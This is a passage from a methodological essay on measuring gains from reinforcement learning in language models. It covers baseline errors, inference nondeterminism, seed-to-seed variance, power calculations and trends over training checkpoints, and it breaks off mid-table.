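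Their results table gives the average score $m$ and the standard deviation $s$ of the $k$ runs, which is enough to calculate a z-score, the gain divided by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_0^2)/k}}$$

Open-RS3 scored 29.7 ± 4.6 on AIME 2024, and the model it started from, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, scored 28.7 ± 4.8. The standard error of the difference is √((4.6² + 4.8²)/10) = 2.1, so $z$ is 1.0/2.1, or about 0.5. For DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, $z$ is 8.3/2.6, or 3.2.

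| Trained model | Baseline, AIME 2024 | After RL | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 28.7% | 28.9% | 0.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 28.7% | 31.3% | 0.9 |
| Open-RS3 | 28.7% | 29.7% | 0.5 |
| STILL-3 | 28.7% | 34.7% | 2.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 28.7% | 37.0% | 3.2 |
| Open Reasoner Zero 7B | 3.3% | 19.7% | 11.8 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench, another competition test, but the table shows no convincing gain for any of the three models. Yang later tested Open-RS3 on 300 physics problems, with the output limit from its training, and also found no convincing gain. Its score differed from the original model's by 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 1.4.

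DeepScaleR's gain held up, and the model also improved on AMC, MATH500 and OlympiadBench. These z-scores account only for prediction noise, so they apply just to these 30 questions. With the previous section's 3.7-point error for new questions, DeepScaleR's $z$ would be a little over 2.

Open Reasoner Zero started from Qwen2.5-7B, which finished nearly all its answers within 2,000 tokens in Yang's test, so a short limit can't explain this gain. It also beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned version on five of the six benchmarks. (Hochlehnert and colleagues write that it did so on all six, but their table has it behind on Minerva, a test of quantitative reasoning, by 31.6% to 34.9%.)

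STILL-3 is harder to judge. Hochlehnert and colleagues report no significant improvement, yet STILL-3's z-score on AIME 2024 is 2.6. The paper's opening graph may explain the difference, since it compares the models' average scores with the spread of the baseline's single runs, which is too wide for judging an average of ten runs. However, the table contains nine RL models built on this baseline. If all nine methods were useless, the chance that at least one would reach 2.6 in either direction would still be about 8%. Yang's results slightly favour a real gain, because STILL-3's finished physics answers were correct more often than the original model's.

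The paper concludes that RL brings modest gains at best and that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, works more reliably. Its measurements support only the narrower conclusion that several small RL models from late 2024 and early 2025 were no better than their starting points, or only slightly better. The same table contains clear gains from RL on base models, including SimpleRL-Zoo and Oat-Zero on MATH500. The comparison with fine-tuning is also uneven, because several of the fine-tuned models learned from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model that got much of its own ability from RL. Their success shows that a small model can learn a lot from a strong one, which is compatible with RL working well.

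Later evidence is more favourable to RL. In Yang's study, 16 of the 20 trained models started from models that already finished at least 93% of their physics answers at the training limit, and reliability rose in all 16.

Even a standardised test can underestimate a baseline model's ability. Hochlehnert and colleagues report that the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.3% on MATH500, while its instruction-tuned version scored 57.5%. Lyu found that nearly all of the base model's outputs ran to a 2,048-token limit, which suggests that it scored low partly because it failed to stop and state an answer.

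### Seven papers with doubtful baselines

In a 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared RL papers. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with either the developer's official figure or the re-evaluation above, which Prabhu co-wrote. They found that most of the papers reported a baseline that was far too low. In several cases, the correctly measured baseline was higher than the score after RL.

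They had to guess the causes from the papers' descriptions of their settings. Baobao Algorithm Notes summarises these guesses in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?* For three papers, the suspected cause is a temperature at or near zero: the study of RL with one training example by Wang, Yang and colleagues, *Verifree*, and *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization*. For *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* and *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, it is mainly the answer format. The cause is less clear for *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* and for *Spurious Rewards*, whose surprising result is that even random rewards improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mathematics score.

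For two of the papers, the MATH500 figures can be used to estimate roughly how much of the reported gain remains after the baseline is corrected. The reported baseline for *Spurious Rewards* comes from Graphcore Research's review of the paper, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, and the figures for the one-example study come from Baobao Algorithm Notes. The corrected baselines come from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

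| Training | Reported baseline | Corrected baseline | Score after RL | Reported gain | Gain left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards, 7B model | 49.4% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Correct rewards, 7B model | 49.4% | 64.3% | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| One example, 1.5B model | 36.0% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 37.6 | 21.9 |

These subtractions are weak evidence because they change the test settings only for the baseline. If better settings would also have added 15 points to the trained model's score, the original gain would stand. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures without rerunning the trained models, so their analysis shows that the gains are uncertain, but not that they are false. They ask researchers to release trained checkpoints and individual outputs so that others can check the gains.

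They also accept that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the trained model sees only the question while the baseline sees a few solved examples first. They defend it by arguing that RL should at least beat a method that requires no training. This is reasonable if the claim is that RL gives the model new reasoning ability, but it is a poor way to measure how much the training itself changed the score, because the two models do different tasks.

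In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team says its results hold across several prompts. The team also reports that putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. This text worked better than the prompts from the SimpleRL-Zoo paper and from Hochlehnert and colleagues. The finding makes the model's "true" baseline harder to determine. It also supports the critics' main point, since changing the prompt raised the score nearly as much as RL with random rewards did. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* still reports gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points.

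### Why the same test can give different answers

Even with identical settings and a temperature of zero, a model can give different answers on different machines, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition, which can vary between machines. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Many evaluations use BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps fewer than three decimal digits.

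Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order varies. To keep a GPU busy, the software divides long sums differently depending on the batch size, the number of requests it processes together. On a shared server, the rounding in one person's request therefore depends on how many other requests arrive at the same time. Yuan, Li and colleagues' *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025) had attributed the changes to the timing of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this because a GPU gives exactly the same result when it repeats the same multiplication on the same data. Changing the number or type of GPUs can also change the order.

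A tiny error can change the next token when two candidates are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model on one setup gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another setup, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. After a change like this, the rest of the reasoning could be completely different. Longer answers are more likely to change. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of flipping, 5% of 500-token answers would change, but 63% of 10,000-token answers would.

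Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. They repeated the test in three number formats, of which the 32-bit FP32 is the most precise. The table gives the standard deviation of the AIME 2024 score in percentage points.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 |
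| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 |

The first two are reasoning models with long answers, and their scores vary the most. The first model's 9.2 points is more than the 6.3 points that Hochlehnert and colleagues found between runs with random sampling. Running the test once at temperature zero therefore does not avoid the noise.

Averaging over repeated runs largely solves the problem. Yuan and colleagues sampled answers at random in BF16 and compared the first model's average scores across six setups. The standard deviation of those averages was 1.7 points with 16 runs per setup and 0.4 points with 64. Ordinary prediction noise of 6.3 points per run would alone produce about 1.6 and 0.8 points, so rounding seems to add little to the variation that researchers should already be averaging out.

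Exact repetition is possible, but it takes more memory or time. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. Thinking Machines Lab instead kept the order of the sums the same for every batch size. Before the change, 1,000 answers to one prompt at temperature zero included 80 different texts. Afterwards, all 1,000 were identical, but in a separate speed test the deterministic version took 42 seconds instead of 26.

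LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. With the option on, 50 trials that had produced up to 18 different outputs produced only one. Fixing the order for every batch size still doesn't guarantee the same result on another type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that guarantees the same result across GPU types by using only operations that follow a common rounding standard. These methods help others reproduce a score, but a reproducible score can still be high by chance.

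### Setting up the comparison

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by measuring the baseline in two ways. The first uses the same code, template, token limit and sampling settings for every checkpoint, including step 0, preferably on the same type of GPU. The difference between checkpoints then comes from training, apart from random noise. The second uses the template, temperature and examples that work best for the untrained model. Suppose the untrained model scores 30% in the shared settings and 38% in its best ones, and the trained model scores 42% in both. Training added 12 points in the shared settings, but only 4 points beyond what the untrained model could reach with better settings.

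Evaluators should choose the best settings using questions separate from those used for the final comparison. If a model were equally good at 11 temperatures, and each average score had a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest of the 11 scores would overstate its ability by about 2.4 points. Evaluators should also put the same effort into tuning the trained model, since tuning only the baseline would bias the comparison in the baseline's favor.

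The output limit in testing should be at least as long as the one in training. Researchers should also report, for each checkpoint, how many answers hit the limit and how many contained no answer that the extractor could read. If either number falls sharply between step 0 and the final checkpoint, part of the gain may come from the model finishing more of its answers or formatting them better. Researchers can test for the first by rerunning both checkpoints with a longer limit, and for the second by rescoring the saved outputs with a more tolerant extractor.

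## Repeating the training run

A fair baseline and enough evaluation runs can establish that one trained model beats its starting point, but not that the recipe would raise the score again. The measured final score of one run has three parts:

$$\text{score} = \mu + r + e$$

Here $\mu$ is the recipe's average final score over all the runs it could produce, $r$ is how far this run happened to land above or below that average, and $e$ is the evaluation error. If researchers train $R$ times and evaluate each final checkpoint $k$ times on the same questions, the variance of the overall average is

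$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}{Rk}$$

Raising $k$ shrinks only the second term. With a single training run, $r$ is the same in every evaluation, so the results contain no information about its size.

Mendi and Bent (2026) ran into this problem in *Why2Speak*, where they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide when to interject in a group conversation. To test how much its decisions depended on its written reasoning, they measured how much more often a decision changed when they replaced all the reasoning with filler text than when they cut it off halfway. Three RL runs with the same reward but different seeds gave differences of +4.6, −7.0 and +11.0 percentage points. Each difference was statistically significant in a test over examples (p ≤ 0.02), so the second run alone would have supported the opposite conclusion from the third.

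Those p-values concern one model's behaviour on further examples. To compare two rewards, Mendi and Bent argue, the training run has to count as the unit of observation, so they had three data points per reward. A second reward, designed to increase the dependence, gave +8.0, +11.0 and +6.3. Its average is 5.6 points higher, but the standard error of that difference is about 5.5 points. (This is a measure of how the model uses its reasoning. It doesn't show that accuracy varies as much.)

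### What changes between two runs

*WinDOM* (2026), which uses GRPO to train a model to locate items on a computer screen, is unusually exact about what a seed controls. The seed selects 8,000 training prompts from a larger pool, sets their order, and controls the random sampling of the model's answers. Three runs from identical starting weights ended within 0.4 to 0.9 points of each other, depending on the test. The paper attributes all of this variation to the seed, but it doesn't report running the same seed twice, which would test this.

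Small differences can grow during RL because the model trains on its own answers. If one sampled answer differs at the first step, the rewards and the update may differ too, and the slightly different model then writes different answers at the next step. In supervised fine-tuning, the training texts stay the same whatever happens early on.

Fixing the seed makes runs repeatable only if the rest of the system is deterministic. *GzDRL* (2026) achieved this in a robot simulator, where five runs with the same seed ended with identical weights. Across five runs with different seeds, the standard deviation of the final returns was 7% of their average. Language model training is rarely deterministic. The rounding differences described in the previous section affect the answers that the model trains on, and many systems generate answers on some machines and update the weights on others. In these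 asynchronous systems, timing affects which version of the model writes each answer.

The training data can matter more than the seed. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model, which operates websites, to correct specific mistakes. For each of three mistakes, they collected three batches of training data and trained with eight seeds on each batch. On the hardest mistake to correct, a failure to click a search filter, the choice of batch accounted for 48% of the variance and the seed for 10%. Another 34% was variation between runs that neither batch nor seed explained. In a separate experiment, they retrained one configuration and saw its success rate go from 5% to 86%.

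These percentages are rough because three batches are too few to estimate how much batches vary in general. The study is also weak evidence about pure RL, since the training combined a GRPO term with imitation of a stronger model's corrections, and on one of the other mistakes the model learned nothing from the GRPO term alone. It is still useful as a warning about data, because Sahu and Pandey found only half as much spread when they resampled from one batch as when they collected new batches. Most seed studies of reasoning keep the training set fixed, which is fine for claims about a recipe on that dataset but omits a source of variation for claims about the method in general.

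Sahu and Pandey also report that, in a separate set of ten runs, outcomes on the hardest mistake have two peaks, with some runs succeeding about 80% of the time and others about 9%. They say a statistical test rejects a single peak, but its p-value is 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. A second method favours two peaks, though ten runs are few for that as well, so the pattern is plausible but not established. If it is real, an average with a standard deviation describes a middling run that rarely occurs. Small studies could also miss the failures entirely. If 30% of runs fail, a set of three will include no failures about a third of the time.

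### How many runs a comparison needs

If two recipes each have $n$ runs whose final scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between their averages has a variance of $2\sigma^2/n$. For 80% power at the 5% level, the true gain $\delta$ has to be 2.8 standard errors, so the number of runs per recipe is

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Verma (2026) uses this formula with a $\sigma$ of about 5 points in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's account of RL on one or a few GPUs. The table compares that $\sigma$ with one of 0.5, close to the smallest values in the literature below.

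| True gain (points) | Runs per recipe, σ = 5 | Runs per recipe, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 1 |
| 3 | 44 | 1 |
| 2 | 98 | 1 |
| 1 | 392 | 4 |

Verma gives 99 runs for a 2-point gain. A tenfold difference in $\sigma$ changes the number of runs needed a hundredfold, so the same 2-point gain can be almost no evidence or fairly strong evidence. With one run per recipe, a recipe that is truly 2 points better will score lower 39% of the time if $\sigma$ is 5, and about once in 400 comparisons if $\sigma$ is 0.5.

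The single runs in the last column are enough only if researchers already know $\sigma$, as the formula assumes. They can't estimate $\sigma$ from one run. If they have to estimate it from the same runs, they need about three per recipe to detect the 2-point gain and about six to detect the 1-point gain.

Verma warns that the $\sigma$ in the formula must be the standard deviation of final scores across independent runs, not the variation between checkpoints within one run or the uncertainty from having a finite set of questions. But a caption in the book describes a 5-point gain as "already defensible at three" runs. With a $\sigma$ of 5 and three runs per recipe, the difference has a standard error of 4.1 points, so noise alone could easily produce a gain that size.

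Repeated evaluations do help when evaluation noise makes up much of the measured $\sigma$. Suppose the true scores of the models that a recipe produces have a standard deviation of 1 point, and one AIME evaluation adds the 4.8 points of prediction noise from the earlier example. Final scores then have a standard deviation of 4.9 points, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 94 training runs per recipe. Evaluating each checkpoint 32 times reduces the standard deviation to 1.3 points and the number of runs to 7 per recipe. Even unlimited evaluation can't reduce that number below 4, because the variation between the models remains.

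Many RL papers compare a trained model with its own checkpoint at step 0. This takes fewer runs than comparing two recipes, because all runs start from the same checkpoint and only the trained model's score varies between them. If researchers have measured the baseline precisely, the 2 in the formula disappears. At a $\sigma$ of 5, detecting a 5-point gain then takes 8 training runs, compared with 32 for two recipes with 16 runs each.

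### What three runs can show

Three seeds are common in papers that repeat training at all. With so few runs, the normal multiplier of 1.96 is much too small, and the interval for the average is

$$\bar x \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{R}}$$

where $s$ is the observed standard deviation and $t$ comes from the t-distribution with $R-1$ degrees of freedom. For three runs, $t$ is 4.30. The next table shows how wide the interval is, and how poorly a few runs determine $\sigma$ itself, assuming roughly normal scores.

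| Training runs | 95% interval for the average | 95% interval for σ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ± 9.0 s | 0.45 s to 32 s |
| 3 | ± 2.5 s | 0.52 s to 6.3 s |
| 5 | ± 1.2 s | 0.60 s to 2.9 s |
| 10 | ± 0.7 s | 0.69 s to 1.8 s |

If three runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, their average is uncertain by more than 12 points either way. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points, the uncertainty is about 1.2 points either way.

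Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) provide a good example in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, although they used supervised fine-tuning rather than RL. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights. With three seeds, the model scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, giving a standard deviation of 4.4 points and an interval for the average of 63% to 85%. They note that the true standard deviation could be anything from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

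Part of this variation came from answer formatting and had little to do with reasoning. The 68.7% model failed to write its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Models trained with the same recipe can evidently differ in how well they learn the answer format.

Three runs can also understate the variation between runs. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports three repeats of RL on a 4-billion-parameter model. The scores on four mathematics tests had standard deviations of 5.1, 3.2, 1.9 and 1.0 points, but the standard deviation of the average score was only 0.2. If the errors on the four tests were independent, it would be about 1.6. The most likely explanation is that the errors happened to cancel. Using 0.2 in the power formula suggests that one run per recipe is enough to detect a 1-point gain, whereas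 using 1.6 suggests that about 40 runs per recipe are needed.

More seeds help less than one might hope. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, calculates from six runs that one comparison would take 94 seeds per configuration, but recommends reading that figure as "more than anyone will train". This is sensible because the 95% interval for $\sigma$ from six runs spans a factor of about four. The required number of runs scales with $\sigma^2$, so its interval spans a factor of about 15.

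### Why the measurements disagree

Published estimates of the spread between runs range from under half a point to tens of points. *SD-Search* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses five seeds for each of two RL methods that train a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares two RL methods on mathematics with three seeds each.

| Source | Training | What the score covers | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
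|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | RL, 1.5B and 7B | Six mathematics tests, 32 answers per question | 0.4–0.6 |
| Ma and colleagues | RL, 3B | Average of seven tests | 0.8 |
| Ma and colleagues | RL, 3B | One test of 125 questions | 2.6–2.8 |
| *Token Value Inequality* | RL, 4B | AIME | 5.1 |
| Verma | RL on one or a few GPUs | Verma's own experiments | about 5 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Fine-tuning, 35B | 1,000 Greek questions | 4.4 |
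| Sahu and Pandey | RL mixed with imitation, 35B | Clicking one search filter | 35 |

Much of the difference comes from the tests. Ma and colleagues' RL models varied by 0.6 to 1.5 points on the six tests with more than 2,000 questions, but by nearly 3 points on the test with 125. For a model that gets 40% of 125 questions right, Wang's theory of prediction noise from the section on error bars predicts about 3 points of variation from sampling alone, so the variation on that test may not reflect any real difference between the trained models. Similarly, the 5.1-point variation on AIME is close to the 4.8 points by which a single fixed checkpoint varied between evaluation runs. *The Illusion of Diversity* averages away most of this noise, which helps explain why its spread is so small.

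How much repeated runs differ also depends on how narrow the measured skill is. An average over thousands of varied questions changes little if a run fails to learn one habit. Sahu and Pandey measured whether the model performs one action at the right moment, so a run that never learns the action scores near zero. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's low run falls between these cases, because one formatting habit affected a large share of the answers.

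Number format can also change the spread within one project. Verma found that $\sigma$ was about three times smaller in training with weights compressed to 4 bits than with 16-bit weights, which cut the runs required for one comparison from 56 to six or seven. Verma doesn't establish why, but the difference means that a $\sigma$ from one paper is a poor guide to another paper's noise, even when both use GRPO on models of similar size.

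Estimation error can't explain the whole gap, because three runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 are compatible with a true value of up to about 3 points, which is still below Verma's 5. But it can easily explain the difference between the two model sizes in *The Illusion of Diversity*. Runs in that study varied slightly less at 7 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion, which doesn't show that larger models train more consistently. Ma and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning varies less than RL, but their standard deviations, from five runs each, were 0.7 points for fine-tuning and 0.8 for RL, too close to support the claim.

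Some large studies provide error bars that leave out the variation between training runs. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 experiments on training data for AI agents, mostly with supervised fine-tuning. Its standard errors come from running the finished model three times on each task. They are useful for comparing two finished models, but too small for deciding which dataset would produce the better model if training were repeated.

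### What carries over from games and robots

Researchers who trained agents for games and simulated robots faced this problem earlier. Sahu and Pandey trace the concern to Henderson and colleagues, who showed in 2018 that deep RL results were sensitive to the choice of seed and to implementation details. Sahu and Pandey summarize their own ten runs with the interquartile mean, a method from Agarwal and colleagues (2021) that averages the middle half of the results so that a few extreme runs don't dominate. This gives a success rate of 56%, with an interval from 19% to 81% calculated by resampling the runs.

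Each run counts as one observation for language models too. The interquartile mean is less useful with only three runs, because the quarter it trims from each end is less than one run. It also hides failed runs by design, so a paper that uses it should still list every score.

The number of seeds customary in simulator research doesn't carry over to language models either. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) used ten seeds for most experiments in a fast robot simulator that runs on a single GPU. Confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, as the t-distribution predicts. Ten language model runs would be much more expensive. But language model runs share a starting checkpoint that already has most of its abilities, whereas agents in simulators usually start from random weights. This probably helps explain how some language model runs can end within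 a point of each other, which partly makes up for having fewer seeds.

### Working with one to three runs

A researcher who can run each recipe only three times can pair the runs by seed, so that both recipes see the training data in the same order, and then analyse the difference for each seed. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, the new method beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on the three seeds at the 1.5-billion-parameter size. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.17, while the two methods' scores have standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.60. The interval for the gain is therefore 1.8 to 2.6 points when the runs are paired, compared with 1.0 to 3.4 when all six are treated as unrelated.

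Pairing doesn't always work this well. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) also compares a new method with GRPO on three shared seeds. On AIME, the differences in pass@1 were −0.1, +1.0 and −0.5 points. These vary slightly more than differences between unrelated runs would, so pairing didn't reduce the noise. This is unsurprising, since the two methods soon produce different answers and the runs drift apart. The new method led on pass@256 with all three seeds. The paper's main experiment used the seed that gave the new method its largest lead on both measures, which shows how a single run can exaggerate a real advantage.

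Finding the same method ahead on all three seeds is weak evidence by itself, because it would happen a quarter of the time if the two methods were equally good. A claim that one method is better has to rest on the size and consistency of the differences.

Researchers can also repeat the training with a smaller model, or with the full model for fewer steps, and use the spread of results to plan the full run. These repeats can expose an unstable recipe using less compute, but they can't guarantee that the full run will be as stable. The 35-billion-parameter examples above show that size alone doesn't prevent large swings.

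Sometimes existing runs can serve as repeats. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had trained 15 models with various recipes, some of which included a second phase of training on ordinary instructions. No single pair of runs could show what that phase did, but comparing the models trained with and without it gave a difference of 6.9 points (p = 0.0008). This works if the two groups don't differ systematically in some other way.

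A series of related runs can also help show whether a result is due to chance. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained separate programming models, each with stricter tests as the reward than the last. On hard problems, stricter tests led to fewer programs that were too slow and more that were wrong. Lucky seeds are unlikely to explain an orderly trend across several runs, and the trade-off also persisted when they changed the seeds.

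With only one run, it is reasonable to make a narrower claim, such as "This checkpoint scores 5 points more than its baseline," which needs no second training run. Verma accepts single-seed results for quantities such as a model's running speed, where repeated measurements within one trial can bound the error, but not for a 2-point accuracy gain from RL. Verma had earlier claimed, based on one seed, that training with 4-bit weights gave the same quality as 16-bit weights, but retracted the claim after applying the power calculation.

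The number of runs should also fit the claim. Sahu and Pandey calculate that five or fewer runs are enough to show that their training beats an untrained model that almost never performs the right action, but that distinguishing two success rates 18 points apart would take about 46 runs for each. *DyJR* (2026) runs each of four RL methods three times. It reports averages of 34.1 for its own method and 32.6 and 31.8 for two rivals, and appropriately describes these as repeated-run comparisons rather than formal significance tests.

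### The cost of repeats

Researchers may not be able to afford this many runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that, for 90% power, they would need 11 runs per recipe to confirm their largest effect and 40 to confirm a smaller one, and they could afford neither. Repeating runs is expensive even for small models. One of Ma and colleagues' runs takes 10 to 12 hours on eight GPUs, so 16 runs of each of their two RL methods would use about 2,800 GPU-hours. For a frontier-scale model, a second run to measure noise could cost as much as the project itself.

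This is a good reason not to demand 16 seeds from everyone, but a weaker reason to skip repeats entirely. Kirouane and Petrocheilos say that their control took one additional training run and invalidated five conclusions they had already written down, and they recommend running it before any comparison of recipes. Even two or three repeats of the baseline recipe can reveal a spread as large as the gains under study, though they can't rule out such a spread.

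Researchers also have some choice in how they spend their compute. Each of Raoof and colleagues' small fine-tuning runs took 160 GPU-hours, so 100 of them would take 16,000. Trying many options once is a reasonable way to find promising ones, since a mistake at that stage does little harm. Repeating the best few with new seeds would add only a small fraction to the total compute, and other people will rely on those results.

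Some groups repeat training runs at scales where others run only once. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that single runs are common in comparisons of pretraining methods at 1 to 8 billion parameters, but uses three seeds for most of its own models up to 3.1 billion. In one configuration, one of the three runs diverged, which a single run could easily have missed. In RL, Khatri and colleagues used three repeats to estimate a ±0.02 spread in the final level of their fitted curves.

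For the largest models, one training run may be all anyone can afford. That explains why evidence from repeat runs is missing, but it doesn't make the recipe's gain any more certain. A gain as large as DeepSeek's may still be convincing, but a 2-point advantage over a rival recipe is only a result about two particular models until someone repeats the training runs.

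## Reading a trend over training steps and choosing a checkpoint

If a researcher can do only one training run, a score that rises over several checkpoints is more convincing than a single final score. But checkpoints from the same run are not independent repeats, and having many of them gives the researcher more chances to pick one that scored high by luck.

### What a steady rise proves

Suppose that training changed nothing. Every checkpoint then has the same true score, and if researchers sample fresh answers each time, luck alone decides the order of the measured scores. There are $m!$ possible orders of $m$ scores, and only one of them rises at every step, so

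$$P(\text{perfect rise}) = \frac{1}{m!}$$

On a flat curve, the chance that scores rise in order is 1 in 6 for three checkpoints and 1 in 120 for five. Five rising scores are therefore good evidence that the model changed on these questions, if the researchers chose those five checkpoints in advance. If a flat curve has 20 checkpoints, there is about an 11% chance that some five consecutive scores rise in order.

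Three rising scores in a row are weak evidence of improvement. *ItColBERT* (2026), which describes a search model for Italian text, reports scores that rise from 0.2982 to 0.2992 to 0.3011 over three neighbouring checkpoints. The paper treats this range as noise and disregards any difference smaller than 0.003 on that test. This is sensible, because the test has only 200 queries and the standard error of one score is 0.02 to 0.03.

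Most real curves dip now and then. Kendall's rank test allows for this by counting the pairs of checkpoints in which the later one scores higher and subtracting the pairs in which it scores lower. If nothing changed during training, this difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{m(m-1)(2m+5)/18}$ for $m$ checkpoints. Ten checkpoints form 45 pairs and give a standard deviation of 11.2. If the later checkpoint scores higher in 34 pairs and lower in 11, the difference is 23, or about 2.1 standard deviations, which just passes the conventional threshold.

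Both calculations have two important limits. The first is that every checkpoint is tested on the same questions. If the model learns a trick that solves three of the 30 questions on AIME, every later checkpoint scores about ten percentage points higher. Those gains all come from the same three questions, so they are not independent evidence of improvement.

The other limit is that each checkpoint is trained from the one before it, so an accidental change early in the run carries over to later checkpoints. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found that models change steadily during RL. They fitted a straight line over training steps to each weight and to the log-probability the model gives each word in a fixed set of texts. Across 13 setups, the line typically accounted for more than 70% of the variation (an R² above 0.7). This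 held even when they raised the learning rate so far that training became less stable and AIME 2024 accuracy dropped by roughly 30%. A model can evidently change steadily in a bad direction, so a smooth curve doesn't show that the recipe reliably improves reasoning.

### Two training curves on SWE-bench Verified

Sida Wang illustrates the problem of shared questions with two real training runs, A and B, which start from the same checkpoint. Each checkpoint attempts the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified once. B's curve lies above A's at every step.

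In theory, this proves little about how the models would do on other tasks, because the wobble in the curves reflects only prediction noise (variation in a model's answers), not data noise (variation in which questions are chosen). If two models never changed their answers, their curves would be flat, but a lead of 52 to 50 on 100 true-or-false questions could still easily disappear on a new set.

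In practice, the curves are a valid guide when prediction noise is much larger than data noise, because the visible wobble is then nearly all the noise there is. For A and B, the data error of the paired difference was only about a sixth of the prediction error. Wang tested the gap by resampling the 500 tasks in three ways:

| Analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Resample the tasks separately for A and B | A wins in many of the samples |
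| Resample the same tasks for both | z = 1.7 |
| The same, with each task's results averaged over five consecutive checkpoints | z = 3.5 |

The rise in the z-score from 1.7 to 3.5 is about what one would expect if the five checkpoints had independent prediction noise. With the prediction error set to 1 and the data error to 1/6, the total error is √(1 + 1/36), or 1.01. Averaging five independent results reduces it to √(1/5 + 1/36), or 0.48. This is a reduction by a factor of 2.1, which would raise a z-score of 1.7 to about 3.6. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints seems to have reduced the noise nearly as well as averaging five new attempts by one checkpoint would have, and it required no new evaluations.

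Averaging slightly changes the claim, which is now about the typical model over that stretch of training instead of one checkpoint. The data noise may also be larger when the two models are less alike, such as an untrained model and one trained for a thousand RL steps. Each curve also comes from only one training run, so a z-score of 3.5 still doesn't establish that B's recipe is better than A's.

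A jumpy curve is a good reason to expect large differences between training runs, but runs may also differ a lot when the curve is smooth. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for using one curve as a guide, based on pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between random seeds and data orders, with correlations of at least 0.9. About 20 checkpoints were enough to estimate the variation between checkpoints well. But a high correlation doesn't mean that the two kinds of variation are equally large. *ItColBERT* warns that its own checkpoints share nearly all of their training history, so the variation between seeds must be larger than the 0.003 range across those checkpoints.

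### Comparing early checkpoints with late ones

The same approach works for testing whether one run improved. Researchers choose an early block $E$ and a late block $L$ of checkpoints before looking at the scores. For each question $i$, they take the average score in each block and subtract:

$$d_i = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{t \in L} s_{i,t} - \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t \in E} s_{i,t}$$

Here $s_{i,t}$ is the score of checkpoint $t$ on question $i$. The gain is the average of the $d_i$, and the paired formula from the section on error bars gives its standard error.

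Suppose each block has four checkpoints, each checkpoint answers the same 30 AIME questions once, and the changes are as follows.

| Change in the share correct | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| +0.75 | 1 |
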